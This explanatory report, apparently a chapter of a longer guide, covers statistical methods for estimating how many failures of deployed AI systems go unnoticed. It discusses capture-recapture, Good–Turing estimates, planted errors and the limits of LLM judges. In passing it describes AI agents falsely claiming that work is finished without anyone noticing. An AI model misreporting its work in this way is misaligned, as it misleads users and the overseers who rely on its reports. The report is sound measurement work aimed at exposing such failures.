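Software engineers took up the idea in the 1970s, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). In 1973 Basin proposed having two people test the same program and treating the defects the first tester found as the marked ones. In the early 1990s Eick and colleagues applied the method to inspections, in which several people independently read the same design document. They did not know how many defects the documents contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought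 they did.

Briand and colleagues ran a harder test, using requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight software professionals had read each document, and the researchers estimated the number of defects from different combinations of these readers. The estimates were usually too low, and with fewer than four readers, none of the six formulas they tried was accurate enough. The formula they came to recommend, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others, gave estimates that were typically 27% too low with three readers. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004), a later review, found that most evaluations recommended the same approach. A developer who has only user reports and one judge has the equivalent of two readers.

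### Subtle failures, dependence and false alarms

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate works if the judge is as likely to find the failures that users report as the ones they don't. Subtle failures break this condition. Suppose the same conversations also contain 300 subtle failures, of which users report 1% and the judge finds 5%.

| | True number | Users report | Judge finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
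| Original failures | 100 | 40 | 60 | 24 |
| Subtle failures | 300 | 3 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Total | 400 | 43 | 75 | 24.15 |

The basic formula now gives about 134 and Chapman's version about 133, although the true total is 400. The 95% interval runs from about 105 to 160. A developer would think that users and the judge had found 70% of the failures between them, when they had found less than a quarter.

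The estimate is wrong because most of the failures that users report are easy to detect, and the judge is good at finding those. It found 56% of the failures that users reported but only 19% of all failures.

The formula would be correct for each group on its own, but the subtle group has almost no overlap. The chance that users and the judge have no subtle failure in common is 86%. In that case, Chapman's version would estimate 63 subtle failures instead of 300. The bias would disappear if one of the lists came from a random audit whose checkers could recognize subtle failures, because the audit would be as likely to include those failures as any others.

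Detectors can also influence each other. In the original example of 100 failures, suppose the judge also reads the users' complaints. It still finds 36 of the 60 failures that users did not report, but the complaints help it find 36 of the 40 that they did. The estimate is then 40 × 72 ÷ 36 = 80 instead of 100. Hiding the users' replies from the judge would prevent this. Two judges that miss the same kinds of failure would also produce an estimate that is too low, and hiding replies would not fix that.

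Specialization has the opposite effect. If users mostly reported damage outside the conversation and the judge mostly found contradictions in tool logs, the overlap might be 12 instead of 24, and the estimate would be 200.

False alarms also push the estimate up. If the judge flags 15 good answers as well as 60 real failures, the estimate becomes 40 × 75 ÷ 24 = 125. The false flags lengthen one list without adding to the overlap, which has the effect of dividing the estimate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. When failures are rare, precision can easily be as low as 21%, which would make the estimate nearly five times too high. Experts can prevent this by confirming each flag before anyone compares the lists.

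Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this inflation in a very large computer-checked proof while testing how well a text search could count references from one file to another. An index built from the compiled files recorded 74,660 such references in a sample of 1,000 files. A simple text search proposed 14,704, of which 82% were correct. Treating the index and the search results as the two lists gave an estimate of about 91,300, which was 22% too high, even though the index already held the correct count. The large sample made the 95% interval narrow (90,654 to 91,930), but the interval did not contain the correct count.

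Mistakes in matching the lists also bias the estimate. If a developer does not realize that a vague complaint and a judge's flag concern the same failure, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. Treating two different failures as one makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Several of these errors can occur together and partly cancel, so a plausible total is not evidence that the method worked.

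### Six conditions for counting actions that no log recorded

Audits of AI agents usually rely on logs, which can be incomplete. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used capture-recapture to estimate the number of missing actions. These were ordinary actions, not failures, but the experiments had a complete count to compare the estimates with, which studies of hidden failures lack.

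In the main experiment, Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and, partway through each run, shut down the programs that forwarded the logs for 15 to 45 seconds. Three incomplete records remained:

1. The agent's own activity log.
2. The access log of the service that received its requests.
3. The final state of the files and data, together with any messages the agent had sent.

Each run had between 316 and 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them appeared in none of the three records. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, and the estimate was typically off by about four actions. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical problems, many apparently caused by a laptop that went to sleep or ran low on battery. Counting all 23 as misses would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%, which is not clearly above Theodoro's 90% target.

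The accuracy of the estimate depended on including the final state. With the two logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average. Both logs had lost records in the same outage, so their overlap was little help in estimating how many actions were missing from both.

Theodoro also took complete logs from other agent sessions and simulated various kinds of loss. All these experiments led to six conditions for using the method. The right-hand column shows how often a 95% interval contained the true number when a condition did not hold.

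| Condition | Result when it did not hold |
|---|---|
| No reliable counter numbers every action (if one does, the developer can simply read the total) | – |
| Auditors can match records of the same action exactly | 89% in one setting and 40% in another |
| At least two logs list every action separately, and neither loses a whole batch at once | 76% when no log listed the actions in a batch; 34% to 61% when a log lost them together |
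| One record is of a different kind from the others | 4% |
| That record shows the actions missing from the other logs as often as it shows the rest | 19% after a modest increase in the loss of actions that the final state did not show |
| The interval allows for records that disappear in blocks | 56% |

These problems did not show in the estimates, so a developer has to check the conditions by studying how the logging system works. In a count of hidden failures, equal visibility would be the hardest condition to meet, because the failures that both users and a judge miss are mostly subtle, and a further source of evidence, such as a customer's accounts, may miss them too.

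One precaution is to give a range that allows for some dependence between the detectors. Theodoro multiplied the estimated number of missing actions by various factors. Ranges that allowed for a factor of up to 1.5 contained the true number in 271 of the 277 runs. In the example with 400 failures, the basic formula estimates that 40 went undetected, but the true number is 306. The factor would have to be nearly eight, and a developer could not tell that from the two lists.

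### Good–Turing estimates and undiscovered defects

User reports also contain information about kinds of failure that nobody has reported yet. If many kinds have turned up only once, more new ones are probably on the way. I. J. Good published an estimate based on this idea in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came out of work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking center. The estimate is:

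Chance that the next report describes a new kind = s ÷ n

Here s is the number of kinds of defect that users have reported exactly once, and n is the total number of reports. If 30 of 1,000 reports describe a kind seen only once, the next report has about a 3% chance of describing a new kind. The reasoning is that if one of the 1,000 reports were removed at random, there would be a 3% chance that none of the other 999 described the same kind.

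*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews the mathematics of the estimate and explains that, on average, it is too high by no more than 1/n for n reports. That is 0.1 percentage points for 1,000 reports. A single estimate can be further off. The review also gives a margin of error that holds however common or rare the various kinds are. At 95% confidence, this margin is about 16 points for 1,000 reports, and narrowing it to one point would take about 257,000 reports. The actual error is usually much smaller than the margin.

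The 3% is a share of reports, not of conversations. If the 1,000 reports came from 100,000 conversations, users would report a new kind in about 0.03% of conversations. The 3% also doesn't show how many kinds are still missing, since a few fairly common kinds could add up to the same chance as many rare ones. Another formula, Chao's lower bound, estimates the minimum number of missing kinds as s² ÷ 2d, where d is the number of kinds that users have reported exactly twice. If d were 10, the formula would give a minimum of 45. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to situations that a deployed system has encountered, but too rarely for anyone to rely on its performance in them.

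In *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) propose using s ÷ n to decide whether software is ready for release. They call it an upper bound on the chance that a user will encounter an undiscovered defect. The fraction tends to be too high because it counts every kind of defect reported once as still unknown.

However, the fraction is an upper bound only on average. In one of the simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the fraction averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%, but the fraction was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of the samples. A developer with a single set of reports would need to add a margin for chance variation.

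The bound also covers only defects that users can report. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that they don't need to know how common each defect is, because a defect that reaches many users will produce many reports. Their argument is reasonable for crashes, but a false claim that work is finished can reach thousands of users without producing any reports.

For example, suppose users report all 1,000 visible failures in 100,000 conversations, and 30 of the reports each describe a kind of failure that no other report describes. Another 5,000 conversations contain false claims of finished work that nobody notices. The estimate is still 3%, because the unnoticed claims add nothing to s or n, even though they make up 83% of the 6,000 failures.

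The way a company handles reports can spoil the estimate even for visible defects. People often don't file a report if somebody else already has, and support teams tend to merge duplicates. If every kind of defect ended up with a single entry, s would equal n and the estimate would be 100%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore recommend software that automatically records how many users each defect affects. Such software can easily count crashes, but to count wrong answers it would need some way to recognize them.

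### Planted errors

A developer can measure the capture rate more directly by planting known faults and counting how many of them users report. In 1972, Mills proposed this approach for testing programs. Suppose users report two of 50 planted faults, a capture rate of 4%, and also report 10 natural failures. If the same rate applies to both, there were 10 ÷ 0.04 = 250 natural failures.

Two reports of planted faults give only a very imprecise estimate. The 95% interval for the capture rate runs from 0.5% to 13.7%, so there could be anywhere from about 73 to 2,000 natural failures. Even this range is too narrow, because it ignores chance variation in the 10 natural reports. Measuring a 4% capture rate to within a fifth of its value would take about 2,300 planted faults. If users reported none of the planted faults, the experiment would set no upper limit on the number of natural failures.

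### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Planted faults may be easier to notice than natural ones, an objection Briand and colleagues cite from a 1984 study of software reliability. If users report 4% of planted faults but only 1% of natural ones, 10 reports of natural faults represent 1,000 faults, but the 4% rate would give an estimate of only 250.

A recent experiment with AI reviewers supports the objection. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, had 12 models look for bugs in code that describes computer chips. For 42 of the designs, there was both a real bug, written by an AI code generator, and a planted one that changed a single operator. In 504 reviews of each kind, the models missed the real bug 28 times and the planted one 9 times. Testing the reviewers only on planted bugs would have underestimated how often they miss real ones by a factor of about three. Mahmud suggests that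 a changed operator is conspicuous, whereas an AI-written bug sits in code generated to look right.

However, a developer can't assume that planted faults are easier than natural ones. *DataTrace* (2026) tested AI agents that trace the cause of errors in a company's data. Almost all the natural incidents were silent mistakes in logic, while the planted faults included other types, some of which produced error messages. Even so, GPT-5 identified the cause on its first attempt in 70% of tests on natural incidents and 43% of tests on planted faults. The study included only 10 natural incidents, and finding the cause of a known problem is a different task from noticing a problem.

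The mix of planted faults also affects the estimate. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in records of AI agents doing medical tasks. An automatic grader caught 91% of them overall but accepted all 38 cases in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. The researchers then examined 587 unaltered runs that the grader had accepted, and a rule-based checker flagged nine. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had not looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision. The 91% would therefore be a poor estimate of how many natural failures of this kind the grader catches. A developer needs a separate capture rate for each kind of failure, which requires planting many more faults.

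Each planted fault also needs a clean version for comparison. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), an LLM judge read only an agent's final reply, and 200 of the planted faults left that reply unchanged. The judge still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the clean versions just as often, so it had not detected the faults. A judge that could see each step flagged every faulty run and none of the 100 clean ones. User reports need the same comparison, because some people complain about correct answers.

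### Planting errors in real use

Planting errors in a live product means giving people answers that the developer knows are wrong. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) did something similar with recruited participants. They built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make certain factual errors. The 177 participants had an online textbook and access to search engines. They could report problems with a button under every answer, and were offered a small bonus for doing so.

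Participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers reported fewer errors. The rate is probably lower in ordinary use, where nobody pays users to look for mistakes.

Participants who encountered the errors answered 25% to 30% of the practice problems correctly, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made no errors. The drop was larger for people who knew less about the subject.

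A live experiment would affect many more people. With a capture rate of 4%, about 2,200 of 2,300 planted faults would go unreported, and each of those could leave somebody relying on a wrong answer. The developer could correct every fault soon afterward, but would then miss late reports. In the monthly revenue example, the missing orders took two months to show up. Asking for consent is fairer to users but would probably make them check more carefully, raising the capture rate above normal.

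The measurement also goes out of date. A follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), found that people detected logical errors more often when the chatbot gave shorter answers. A developer would therefore have to plant errors again whenever a new model answered in a different style.

Developers can avoid most of these problems by using natural failures instead of planted ones. Suppose a random audit finds 200 failures and users had already reported eight of them. The capture rate is then 4%, and nobody received a wrong answer for the study. The developer can also tell the other users about the errors. Planted faults are much less troubling for testing a judge, because the developer can put them in copies of old conversations that no user will see. OverclaimBench likewise planted its defects in test files.

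### Comparison of the methods

| Method | What it estimates | Key assumption | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting user reports | Failures that users noticed and reported | The capture rate is the same for every kind of failure and does not change | Too low, especially for hidden failures |
| Manski's bounds | The possible range of user satisfaction | None about who leaves a rating | No bias, but the range is usually too wide to be useful |
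| Reweighted ratings | The share of users who are satisfied | Within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating | Satisfaction too low if dissatisfied users click more; correctness too high if wrong answers please users |
| Random audit | The failure rate in conversations that auditors can read | Checkers recognize the failures | Too low if checkers miss some; unknown for conversations they cannot read |
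| Simulated deployment | A new model's failure rate before release | The simulation resembles the live product, and the graders are accurate | Either way |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | The failure rate, from a judge's flags | The judge's error rates have not changed | Too low if failures have become subtler; too high if false flags have increased |
| Prediction-powered inference | The failure rate, from a judge's flags and expert labels | The experts are right, and their sample matches current use | Too low if experts miss failures |
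| Capture-recapture | The total number of failures | Finding a failure with one detector does not change the chance that the other finds it | Usually too low; too high with false alarms or specialized detectors |
| Good–Turing estimate | The chance that the next report describes a new kind of failure | Reports are a random sample of failures, and nobody has merged duplicates | Slightly too high for failures that users report; far too low if it stands for all failures |
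| Planted errors | The capture rate, and from it the number of failures | Users are as likely to report planted faults as natural ones | Number of failures too low if planted faults are easier to notice |
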